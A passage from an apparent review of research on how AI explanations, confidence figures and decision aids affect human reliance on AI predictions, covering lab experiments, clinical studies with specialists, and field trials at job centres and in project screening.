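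In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. Explanations opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, raised people's confidence more than short ones, and short ones raised it more than a statement of certainty alone. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with only the statement of certainty (57%).

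The wording had a strong effect, so matching it to the model's real confidence could help. To estimate how much, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the existing responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. Nobody used a system that consistently matched wording to confidence, so this is a simulation from existing data and not a test of the design.

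Even in the simulation, participants' own answers were no more accurate. Someone who suspects that answer C is wrong still has to choose between A, B and D, and these participants rarely knew the subject. When they overrode the model in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A loan officer can make better use of a warning because she has only two options and can send a doubtful file for a second review. The value of a confidence figure also depends on the task, as Cohen and colleagues found with visual puzzles and law-school questions.

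Confidence figures may also affect how people use explanations. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications. Everyone saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw the factors behind each prediction, and others saw rules or a summary describing the model more generally. The table shows how often people agreed with correct predictions, as implied by the paper's regression.

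| Explanation | AI's confidence low | AI's confidence high |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or model summary | 49% | 73% |
| Factors behind this prediction | 59% | 81% |

High confidence had a larger effect than the kind of explanation. But an AI tends to be most confident on easy cases, which people would probably have got right more often anyway, so the confidence figure may account for only part of that effect.

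When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, showing the factors behind its prediction made people who don't enjoy effortful thinking copy its mistakes less often, and people who do enjoy it copy them more often. This result is based on 133 decisions, and the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. According to the text, copying in the first group fell from about 28% to 11%, but the regression table implies a fall from 81% to 62% on job applications. This evidence is too weak to justify a bank giving different officers different screens.

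### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can also change what people do before they see an explanation. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. For example, a system might ask for the user's own decision first or show the advice only on request. The researchers reported that such steps can reduce overreliance.

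In a follow-up study, *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time with one of six further aids, such as a written explanation or the AI's confidence.

People often followed the AI's mistakes even though they had decided on an answer first. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had initially gotten right (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of the 481 they had initially gotten wrong (42%). Everyone decided first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

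Only 18 people used each of the six aids. Showing the AI's confidence improved accuracy most clearly (p = 0.004). Accuracy didn't improve significantly when the AI asked questions to make people reflect, or when people were asked to enter their own confidence. Chen and colleagues contradict themselves about whether written or visual explanations improved accuracy, so neither result is usable. People who saw written explanations rated the system as more reliable afterwards, but also as more complex. Their trust in it didn't change significantly.

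In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made an independent decision and then saw no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning from the AI. In some rounds, they also had relevant information that the AI lacked. Seeing the reasoning made them trust the AI more and use their own information less. A loan officer who knows that an account balance is out of date could likewise give that knowledge less weight after reading a detailed rationale.

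People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may hold on to a wrong one if the AI agrees with it. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, one of a team's two AIs sometimes repeated the team's wrong guess while the other gave the right answer. In those cases, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Guessing first may have made them more attached to the wrong answer, but every team guessed first, so there is no comparison to test this.

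The main practical drawback is the time required, because an officer who must decide every file before seeing the prediction does as much work as she would without the AI. Less demanding steps can also slow people down. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites experiments by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which some measures reduced overreliance on language models but slowed decisions. A bank could limit the extra time by requiring a first decision only on a random sample of files or on those where the model's confidence is low.

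### Explanations on request

Showing explanations only on request saves reading time and leaves the choice to the user, but it works only if people ask for explanations when they need them. Cau and Spano report that explanations on request didn't significantly reduce overreliance in their earlier study of job applications.

People may also have reasons not to ask for an explanation. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers, deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender with an AI's predictions of default risk. Some participants earned a bonus that depended on repayment, while the others' pay didn't depend on it. In the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan planned for 2,500 participants and several explanations, including one based on SHAP that covered the borrowers' finances and another that added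 race and gender.

About 80% of participants chose to see the risk prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of a December 2025 version of the paper. Participants whose pay depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

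Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Anyone who learned that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers might feel obliged to overrule it, and could lose money by doing so. Two other results support this reading. Participants who saw such an explanation were more likely to overrule the AI's profit-maximising recommendation. The two pay groups also avoided explanations at almost the same rate when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender.

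A second experiment removed the moral conflict, and people still undervalued explanations. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the applicant had a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

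This lowered the amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation by 25.6%, although it should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap was the reason for the label, they now knew that the AI had misread it and could safely discount its warning. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers walked them through this logic.

The loan officer who most needs an explanation is one who knows something the model doesn't, but she may not realise that she should ask for it. Officers whose bonuses depend on repayment may prefer not to know. Both are reasons for a bank to show explanations by default, at least when an officer has added information to the file that the model didn't use.

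### Effects on right and wrong predictions

The table compares each choice with showing the AI's answer alone, unless it names another comparison.

| Choice | Effect on right predictions | Effect on wrong predictions | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer only | Accepted more often (74% against 60%) | Accepted slightly more often (58% against 54%) | Weak: 25 people per group |
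| Arguments for and against | Accepted more often (68% against 60%) | Accepted less often (47% against 54%) | Weak: 25 people per group |
| Neutral narrative | Followed more often | Followed more often | Good for overall reliance (320 people), weaker for the split between right and wrong |
| Persuasive wording | No significant change in overall reliance | No significant change in overall reliance | Moderate: same experiment, but slower decisions only with extreme wording |
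| Plain steps instead of a plan | Fewer false alarms (8% against 19%) | More errors located (96% against 57%) | Weak: 50 people and planted errors |
| Links to accurate sources | Followed more often (73% against 67%) | Followed less often (68% against 78%) | Good: 308 people, but only factual questions |
| Citing specific evidence | Teams dropped wrong guesses 12% more often | Not reported separately | Weak: 23 players, not randomized |
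| Long explanation instead of a short one | More confidence in the answer | More confidence in the answer | Moderate: 179 people, older models |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Easier to tell from wrong answers | Easier to tell from right answers | Weak: simulated, with no gain in decisions |
| Deciding first | Not isolated | Less overreliance reported in 2021 | Mixed: the 2025 follow-up had no group that skipped this step |
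| Explanation on request | Not reported | No significant fall in overreliance | Limited: one study of job applications, and many people don't ask |

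## Studies with doctors and other specialists

Unlike most online participants, a specialist can compare an explanation with what she already knows. If a heat map for a diagnosis of pneumonia covers the patient's shoulder, a radiologist knows that something is wrong. But specialists also work quickly and are often interrupted. *Attention Was All It Needed. Now It's Taking Ours* (Kim, 2026) cites an observational study in which radiologists were interrupted more than five times an hour, which took up 18% of their working time. A radiologist who is interrupted that often may never look at an explanation that takes 20 seconds to check.

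Experiments with specialists are rare. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which only about 20% of evaluations of explanation methods involved users, and about 5% had real users do a real task.

### Warnings of low blood oxygen during surgery

Prescience, which Lundberg and colleagues presented in 2018, was an early system that explained live predictions to doctors. The review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* says that it used the standard sensors in an operating room to predict the risk of low blood oxygen during general anaesthesia, and showed the factors behind each prediction. An anaesthetist might see, for example, that the patient's weight and a drop in the volume of each breath were raising the risk. During the operation, she could act only on the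 breath volume, by adjusting the ventilator.

Lundberg and colleagues tested Prescience by replaying recorded operations to anaesthetists, who anticipated low oxygen better with its risk estimates and the factors behind them than with no help. The risk estimates alone might have produced the whole improvement, because the study didn't test them without the factors. Because the operations were recorded, the test also couldn't show whether the warnings would have helped anaesthetists prevent low oxygen.

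Anaesthesia researchers now commonly explain their models' predictions, mostly with SHAP. But Wang, Song and Wang (2026) report in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that clinicians still rarely use prediction models at the bedside, even though the models outperform conventional scoring tools.

### Heat maps of circuit boards and lungs

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence in favour of explanations for specialists. In two experiments, every participant saw the same AI score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map.

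The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, where 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years of experience each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison, and the heat map marked where the inspected board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Their heat map marked the regions that contributed most to the AI's score.

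Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good images people passed and the share of bad images they caught. A worker who approved every board would score only 50%, although 86% of the boards were fine.

| Measure | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
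| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Typical time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

With heat maps, the factory workers accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, without taking longer. Of the workers with heat maps, 73% did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

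However, the result for wrong predictions is based on very few mistakes. The AI's published detection rates imply that it made only five in the 200 images. By the same arithmetic, workers with heat maps accepted about 4 wrong predictions out of 130, and workers without them accepted about 15 out of 110. The difference was statistically significant, but one careless worker could account for a third of those 15.

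The radiologists' results are more mixed. Heat maps didn't help them find more lesions. All of the improvement came from the 43 healthy X-rays, where radiologists with heat maps reported lesions in about 10, compared with about 14 for those with only the score. Fewer false alarms matter because each one could send a healthy patient for a CT scan. But radiologists with heat maps also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that difference, and it could easily be chance, because this AI also made only five mistakes and the difference amounts to about a third of an image per radiologist. Still, they explain the success of heat maps by saying that specialists were more likely to follow right predictions and overrule wrong ones, and only the factory results fit this explanation.

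A likely reason for the contrast is that the factory worker can check the heat map against a faultless board. If the map marks a spot where a component should be, she compares that spot on the two boards. A radiologist still has to decide whether a marked shadow is a lesion, and has no image of the same patient's lungs without one for comparison.

### A model with a consistent bias

A model may also make systematic errors because it learned a misleading shortcut from its training data. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from such a model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with lab results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient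 was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the descriptions came with an AI prediction, and half of the participants also saw heat maps.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the changes from that level, based on figures in Healthcare Dive.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
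| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | About −9 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points that the biased model cost, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The bias was visible in the heat maps, which explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It is surprising that these heat maps helped so little, because almost nobody in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze study accepted a wrong route once its error was obvious.

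One possible reason is that the participants, who were not radiologists, took a bone highlighted on the heat map as a place to look rather than as a sign that the model was using the wrong evidence. Another possible reason is that spotting the flaw didn't tell them the correct diagnosis. A clinician who realises that the model based "pneumonia" on bone density still doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia, whereas a factory worker who finds nothing wrong at the marked spot can usually approve the board.

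With the standard model, the heat maps added 1.5 points. Senoner and colleagues discuss an earlier study with a similar design and the same gain, and suggest that biased explanations may have reduced the benefit there by making participants trust the AI less. If so, a hospital that used a good model for one condition and a biased model for another could lose some of the good model's value.

### Marks on brain scans and X-rays

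In the most complete comparison, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*) had 125 people judge the same 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction, and once with a prediction plus marks on the scan. Yesil (2026, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*) summarizes the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health* and adds that 50 participants were radiologists, 75 were novices (other physicians and trainees), and the AI was right in 80% of cases.

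The marks made people less likely to reject correct predictions. They also improved performance and confidence, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Over the whole experiment, ignoring correct predictions hurt performance more than following wrong ones.

That comparison depends on the AI's accuracy. When the AI makes 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, a doctor has four times as many chances to err by ignoring it as by following it. In simulations with over 300 medical professionals, *Calibrating Reliance* also found that ignoring AI advice was the more common and more serious error, though participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's.

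Yesil reports that accurate AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. For a doctor who would be right 80% of the time alone, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. But the comparison is with reading scans without AI and covers only cases where the AI was right, so the figure doesn't measure what the annotations added to the prediction. Doctors also read scans about 1.8 seconds faster with accurate, annotated advice than without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

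Explanations that mark the patient's own scan also seem to work differently from those that make comparisons with other patients. Kraft and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on chest X-rays that compared explanations pointing to features of the image with explanations based on typical examples of a diagnosis. Radiologists given the image-based explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice, although they were largely unaware of this influence. Everyone in that comparison received an explanation, so it doesn't show whether either kind was better than the prediction alone.

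In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. The sonographers then also saw explanations that compared the image with typical examples the model had learned. These had uneven effects, and some sonographers did worse with them. The explanations made the group more confident, but didn't significantly change how much they relied on the model.

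### Reviewing sleep recordings

To diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea, specialists spend hours going through a night's recordings and marking arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that appear in the brain's electrical activity. Kraft and colleagues studied this task with eight professionals, each working on about 12 hours of recordings. The professionals did some of the work without AI, some with an AI that only marked events, and some with a "white-box" version. This version also showed the AI's confidence, the threshold it used and the signals that had most influenced each detection. To keep this readable, it displayed at most ten signals, over the minute around the event.

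The specialists had the AI's help either from the start or as a check after they had marked the recording alone. As a check, the white-box version improved their performance on individual events by a median of about 30% compared with the plain version. The check took longer, and most participants preferred help from the start. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor or no changes.

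The researchers set the AI's threshold to avoid missing arousals, even if that meant more false alarms, so a large part of the specialist's job is to reject events that aren't arousals. Explanations suit this task because they show her the exact seconds and signals the AI used.

It is hard to credit the 30% to the explanations alone, because the white-box version also added the confidence and the threshold. A specialist could find doubtful events from the confidence figures without looking at the attributions. The estimate is also rough, because the study had only eight people. To show that people did better with AI help than without it, the study compared their marks with the clinical standard that Kraft and colleagues used to train the AI. Anyone who copied the AI would tend to move closer to that standard, even where other experts would disagree with it.

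### What expertise changes

If specialists benefit because they can check explanations against their knowledge, they should gain more than non-specialists. The evidence for this is weak. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with crowdworkers, the heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the benefit apparently didn't require years of experience with circuit boards, perhaps because the picture of a faultless board gave people the knowledge they needed.

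In medicine, people with less expertise sometimes gained more from explanations. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found that annotated advice helped physicians who were not radiologists when the advice was correct. Kraft and colleagues note that the experienced specialists in that study got no significant benefit. A mark on an abnormality is more useful to an emergency doctor who might have missed it than to a radiologist who would have found it anyway.

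The same lack of knowledge makes wrong advice more dangerous. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study in which the people with the least medical knowledge were the most likely to be misled when an explained prediction was wrong. Expertise may therefore reduce both the benefit of a right explanation and the harm of a wrong one. A hospital that tests a display on senior radiologists could underestimate both effects on the emergency doctors who use it.

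Specialists can also treat an explanation as confirmation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted the AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own. The correlation was tiny (0.087), and the analysis covered only cases where they already agreed with the AI's diagnosis. An effect that small would hardly matter on its own, but a dermatologist and an AI can agree on the reasons for a diagnosis and both be wrong.

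### Evidence to inspect and errors to see

The clearest success was in the factory, where the AI was accurate and its explanations pointed to something a worker could check in seconds. Other studies lacked either an accurate AI or explanations that users could check that quickly.

An explanation may let a specialist check only part of a decision. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists assessed an AI that classified cancers by stage, or how far they had spread. One kind of explanation let them verify individual lesions but not how the AI got from the lesions to the stage. They trusted another kind most because it resembled clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort to follow.

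Written explanations can break a diagnosis into parts that a doctor can check. If one part mentions fluid around the lung, the doctor can look for it in the image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to diagnose radiology cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 7.2% over the model's standard output, but the groups given these two outputs had only 23 and 24 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

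A heat map may add nothing when a specialist can't learn much from the highlighted region. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but this further increase was not significant.

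The value of a heat map, like that of Cohen and colleagues' displays, depends on how often the AI is right. At the rates Senoner and colleagues measured for radiologists, heat maps would increase the number of correct decisions whenever the AI was right more than about 42% of the time. The X-ray AI was right on 90% of images. But this calculation counts every error equally, although a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary scan.

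*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) tested a less reliable AI on another inspection task. Performance improved when the AI was right, but losses when it was wrong offset the gains. The researchers found little sign that people followed highlights blindly, and considered whether the AI's frequent mistakes had kept them alert. Inspectors can lose time and attention to a misplaced highlight even if they reject it.

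An accurate explanation can also make a wrong prediction harder to reject. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations in medical imaging, found that explanations helped when their correctness matched the AI's. When the AI was right but its explanation contained many inaccuracies, performance suffered. When the AI was wrong, a correct explanation misled users into agreeing. For example, an AI might correctly describe a shadow in the lower left lung but wrongly call it pneumonia. A doctor who finds the shadow where the AI said it was may then accept the diagnosis too.

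A recent mammography experiment found that explanations made specialists less likely to follow plausible AI mistakes. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's ratings, making them wrong but not obviously so. With ordinary AI help, radiologists who saw the altered rating first followed it in 65 of 180 cases. Those who read the mammogram first did little better, changing a correct assessment to match the altered rating in 61 of 180. Explanations reduced both rates. However, if the explanations came from the original, unaltered analysis, they would have contradicted the altered ratings. When an AI makes its own mistake, the explanation comes from the same faulty analysis and may not contradict the rating.

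## Field trials in working organisations

A field trial shows people explanations during their ordinary work. Most of the experiments with doctors instead used past scans or written cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. In a field trial at a bank, loan officers would see attributions on their own files for months, with customers waiting for decisions. Any habits they formed, such as never reading the attributions, would affect the results.

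But the researchers would lose some control. Officers can look at each other's screens, so the researchers would probably have to assign whole branches to one display or the other, and the bank might offer only a few branches. Each file would normally go to one officer, so the researchers couldn't compare many officers' decisions on the same file.

### Risk factors at six job centres

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registers there as unemployed, a counsellor must rate the person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw an XGBoost model's estimate of this risk, given as a probability and a rating of low, medium or high. They could keep the model's rating or replace it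 with their own.

At three of the centres, 79 counsellors also saw six factors chosen by SHAP. For a high rating, these were the six that raised the predicted risk most. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres saw no factors.

The service finds out what happened to everyone, whatever rating they received, whereas a bank never sees how refused loans would have turned out. Wan and colleagues collected the outcomes in December 2021, about 18 months after the last people registered. But a rating can change the outcome. If a counsellor rates someone as high risk, arranges extra training and the person soon finds a job, the rating counts as a mistake.

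Wan and colleagues expected explanations to do harm when they displayed a factor that counsellors interpreted differently from how the model used it. To find such factors, they studied the counsellors who weren't shown SHAP explanations, because the explanations couldn't have influenced their decisions. They fitted one regression to find which characteristics of jobseekers were associated with the model's predictions, and another to find which were associated with counsellors raising or lowering its ratings. Both were LASSO regressions, which set weak effects to zero so that only the more important characteristics remain. The table gives some of the results.

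| Jobseeker's characteristic | Model's prediction | Counsellors' changes to the rating |
|---|---|---|
| College education | Higher risk | Mostly lowered it |
| Left last job by mutual agreement | Higher risk | No clear pattern |
| Receives a social integration subsidy | Higher risk | No clear pattern |
| Has a personal employment plan | No clear pattern | Mostly lowered it |
| Nationality outside the EU and EEA | No clear pattern | Raised it slightly |

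College education was the only factor on which the two clearly conflicted. Wan and colleagues inferred this belief from what counsellors did as a group, so individual counsellors may have thought otherwise.

They then examined 5,728 cases that the model had rated high risk. When college education was not among the displayed factors, counsellors with SHAP were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than counsellors without it. When it was displayed, they lost a further 10.4 points, which makes the total gap 13.9. (The comparison is with similar cases at the other centres, where SHAP would have displayed college education if the counsellors had been able to see it.)

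Most of the extra loss came from cases where counsellors overruled the model. For cases involving college education, adding up the paper's regression coefficients gives an accuracy about 19 points lower with SHAP than without it when counsellors overruled a high rating, and about 7 points lower when they kept it. These two figures are less reliable than the overall gap, because SHAP may also have changed which ratings counsellors overruled.

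Wan and colleagues argue that this happened because the display drew counsellors' attention to the disputed factor and away from the rest of the file. A counsellor who sees "college education" listed as a reason for high risk may think the model is obviously wrong, and overlook that the jobseeker is 58 and has been out of work for months. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022), an earlier paper on the trial, likewise argues that explanations let counsellors' prior beliefs influence their decisions. Neither argument is based on a direct measurement of attention.

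With the SHAP display, counsellors who kept a high rating that had college education among its reasons were about 0.17 points more confident on a five-point scale than counsellors without SHAP. Wan and colleagues also say the display made counsellors less confident when they overruled the model, but their coefficients imply a drop of only 0.06 points compared with counsellors who overruled it without SHAP.

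The counsellors' view of graduates may have had some merit. In the group without SHAP, overruling a high rating was associated with a 43-point drop in accuracy in ordinary cases, but a drop of only about 16 points in cases where college education would have been displayed. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, found that counsellors in Flanders appeared to have valuable private information, so counsellors may sometimes be right to overrule a model. Wan and colleagues accept that this kind of conflict could improve decisions elsewhere, and that an organisation can't tell in advance whether it will help or harm.

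The researchers recommend telling counsellors why the model links a degree with long unemployment, and later showing them which ratings were wrong. The counsellors in the trial received no such feedback.

### Three centres against three

The 10.4-point harm may be less certain than its standard error of 3.0 suggests. That calculation appears to treat the 5,728 cases as independent, but Wan and colleagues randomised six centres rather than individual people, and counsellors at the same centre share managers, habits and a local job market. The paper doesn't mention adjusting its margins of error for this.

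There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. If SHAP had no effect and the centres differed only in their local conditions, one of those 20 choices would still produce the largest loss for the SHAP group, and swapping the two groups would produce the largest gain. Even the most extreme result would therefore have a 1 in 10 chance of arising from the draw alone, counting both directions. A comparison based strictly on the randomisation of centres could not reach the usual 1 in 20 significance threshold, however many jobseekers registered.

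Local conditions could also produce this pattern. The trial ran into the first months of the pandemic. If employers near the three SHAP centres stopped hiring graduates and employers elsewhere didn't, more of the model's warnings about graduates would have come true at those centres. Counsellors who overruled the warnings would then have been wrong more often, regardless of what their screens showed. Wan and colleagues adjusted for the quarter in which each person registered, which removes changes common to all six centres but not differences between towns.

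The trial also had no group that worked without the model, so it doesn't show whether the predictions helped. It is good evidence that an explanation can make decisions worse in real work, but only weak evidence of how often this happens or how much worse the decisions get.

### Screening health projects with GPT-4

The second trial randomised people instead of sites, which allows a much firmer comparison. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes this trial, run with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. MIT Solve's staff screen thousands of applications a year and discard about half before outside judges see the rest. The researchers, from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington, had 228 people screen 48 real applications to a 2024 competition on health equity. The screeners were 72 MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates and 156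 students or recent graduates.

Screeners used five criteria to decide whether each project should go forward. MIT Solve regards three as matters of fact, such as whether the project has at least a prototype, and two as matters of judgment, such as whether the project is good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, a short rationale and a percentage, and the researchers treated anything below 75% as a recommendation to reject. At this threshold, GPT-4 recommended passing only 20 of the 48 projects.

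Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with its rationale. Agreement with GPT-4 was 54% when people couldn't see its recommendation, 73% when they could, and 75% when they also saw the rationale. The small difference between the last two figures is an average that obscures a larger difference. The table gives the share of projects that people passed, calculated from the paper's simplest regressions.

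| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a matter of fact | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 76% | 56% | 45% |

The rationale made a clear difference only in the last row, where it lowered the pass rate by a further 11.5 points (p = 0.006). People working alone also disagreed with GPT-4 most in these cases. A screener can check an application for a prototype, but she has nothing definite to check when GPT-4 rejects a project as not good enough, and a fluent rationale may persuade her. Students and people from MIT Solve responded similarly to these rejections.

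Agreeing more often with GPT-4 would help if it was usually right. The researchers compared people's choices with experts' assessments of the projects, but successive versions of the paper describe the results differently. In the first version, people who saw only the recommendation picked better projects than people without AI and people who also saw rationales. A conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than people alone, and that adding rationales did not improve quality. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the newest version finds that recommendations improved decisions when shown alone but not with rationales.

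The versions differ on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI. In each version, people with rationales followed the recommendation more but did no better than people who saw only the recommendation.

Rationales also led people to reject more projects that the experts would have advanced. According to Wright's quotation from the newest version, these wrong rejections rose "substantially", but Wright gives no figure. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that four experts set the standard, and that wrong acceptances fell. Whether this is a bad trade depends on which error does more harm. MIT Solve might permanently lose a valuable project by rejecting it, whereas accepting a weak one takes up some of a reviewer's time. A fraud team might prefer wrong rejections to wrong acceptances.

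The number of wrong rejections also depends on the 75% threshold, which Lane and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. A lower threshold would have produced fewer recommendations to reject, and so fewer cases where reading a rationale could lead someone to reject a good project.

The applications were real, but this trial was less like ordinary work than the job-centre trial. Two people normally screen each application, but here about 63 did, so each person's verdict mattered little. The verdicts were also judged against expert opinion rather than the later success of the projects.

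Screeners also had only two and a half minutes per project. Each rationale ran to about 200 words, so five would take most people about four minutes to read, not counting the application. Screeners took about as long with rationales as without, so any time they spent reading GPT-4's arguments left less time for the project itself. With more time, they might have used the same rationales as a guide to what to check.

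### Clicks, glances and opened explanations

For three of the four groups of participants, Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks on the screening page. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a project over a matter of fact and gave a rationale, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Each 2.7-fold increase in clicks was associated with a rise of about a third in the odds of passing the project, beyond any change associated with the same increase among people without AI.

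On matters of judgment, the clearest pattern was that, among people who saw only the recommendation, those who clicked more were more likely to reject the project, as GPT-4 advised. Lane and colleagues suggest that these people were looking for the reason for GPT-4's recommendation, while people who already had a rationale saw less need to look.

Clicks are a poor measure of what people read because they included every action on the page, such as opening the criteria or a project summary. The researchers also didn't assign people to click more or less, so disagreement with GPT-4 may have caused the clicks. Someone who already disagreed may have clicked around the application to find support for her view.

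*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to test a prototype that advises on hospital shift plans. The prototype was not in daily use. When the advice came with an explanation, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to judge, so the explanation seems to have replaced some of their own checking. They accepted about as much of the advice as before and were no more confident in their decisions. Several said that explanations made them more willing to act on advice, but their questionnaire scores for trust didn't rise significantly.

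None of these studies records whether staff opened an explanation on a live case and what they did next. The job-centre display showed SHAP's factors for every case, so counsellors had nothing to open, and Wan and colleagues don't report how often counsellors looked at them. Chan's experiment recorded who chose to see an explanation, but the participants were only playing the part of loan officers. The studies also don't cover hospital alarms or fraud alerts, where staff handle many similar cases and software could easily log each click. They can't show how often a nurse or a fraud analyst would open an explanation, or whether she would stop after the first month.

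Such a log would also be easy to misread as evidence that explanations lower accuracy. Suppose a fraud team handles 1,000 alerts and opens the explanation only for the 200 hardest. Explanations raise the team's accuracy on those 200 from 60% to 70%, but it gets 95% of the 800 easy alerts right without opening any.

The explanations led to 20 corrected decisions and raised the team's overall accuracy from 88% to 90%, but they would appear harmful in the log, which would show 70% accuracy where analysts opened the explanation and 95% where they didn't. To detect the benefit, the company would have to make the explanation available on a random half of alerts and compare all the alerts in each half, opened or not. It would also have to investigate some of the alerts that analysts dismissed, because otherwise it would never learn which of those were fraud.

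### Ratings from a large bank

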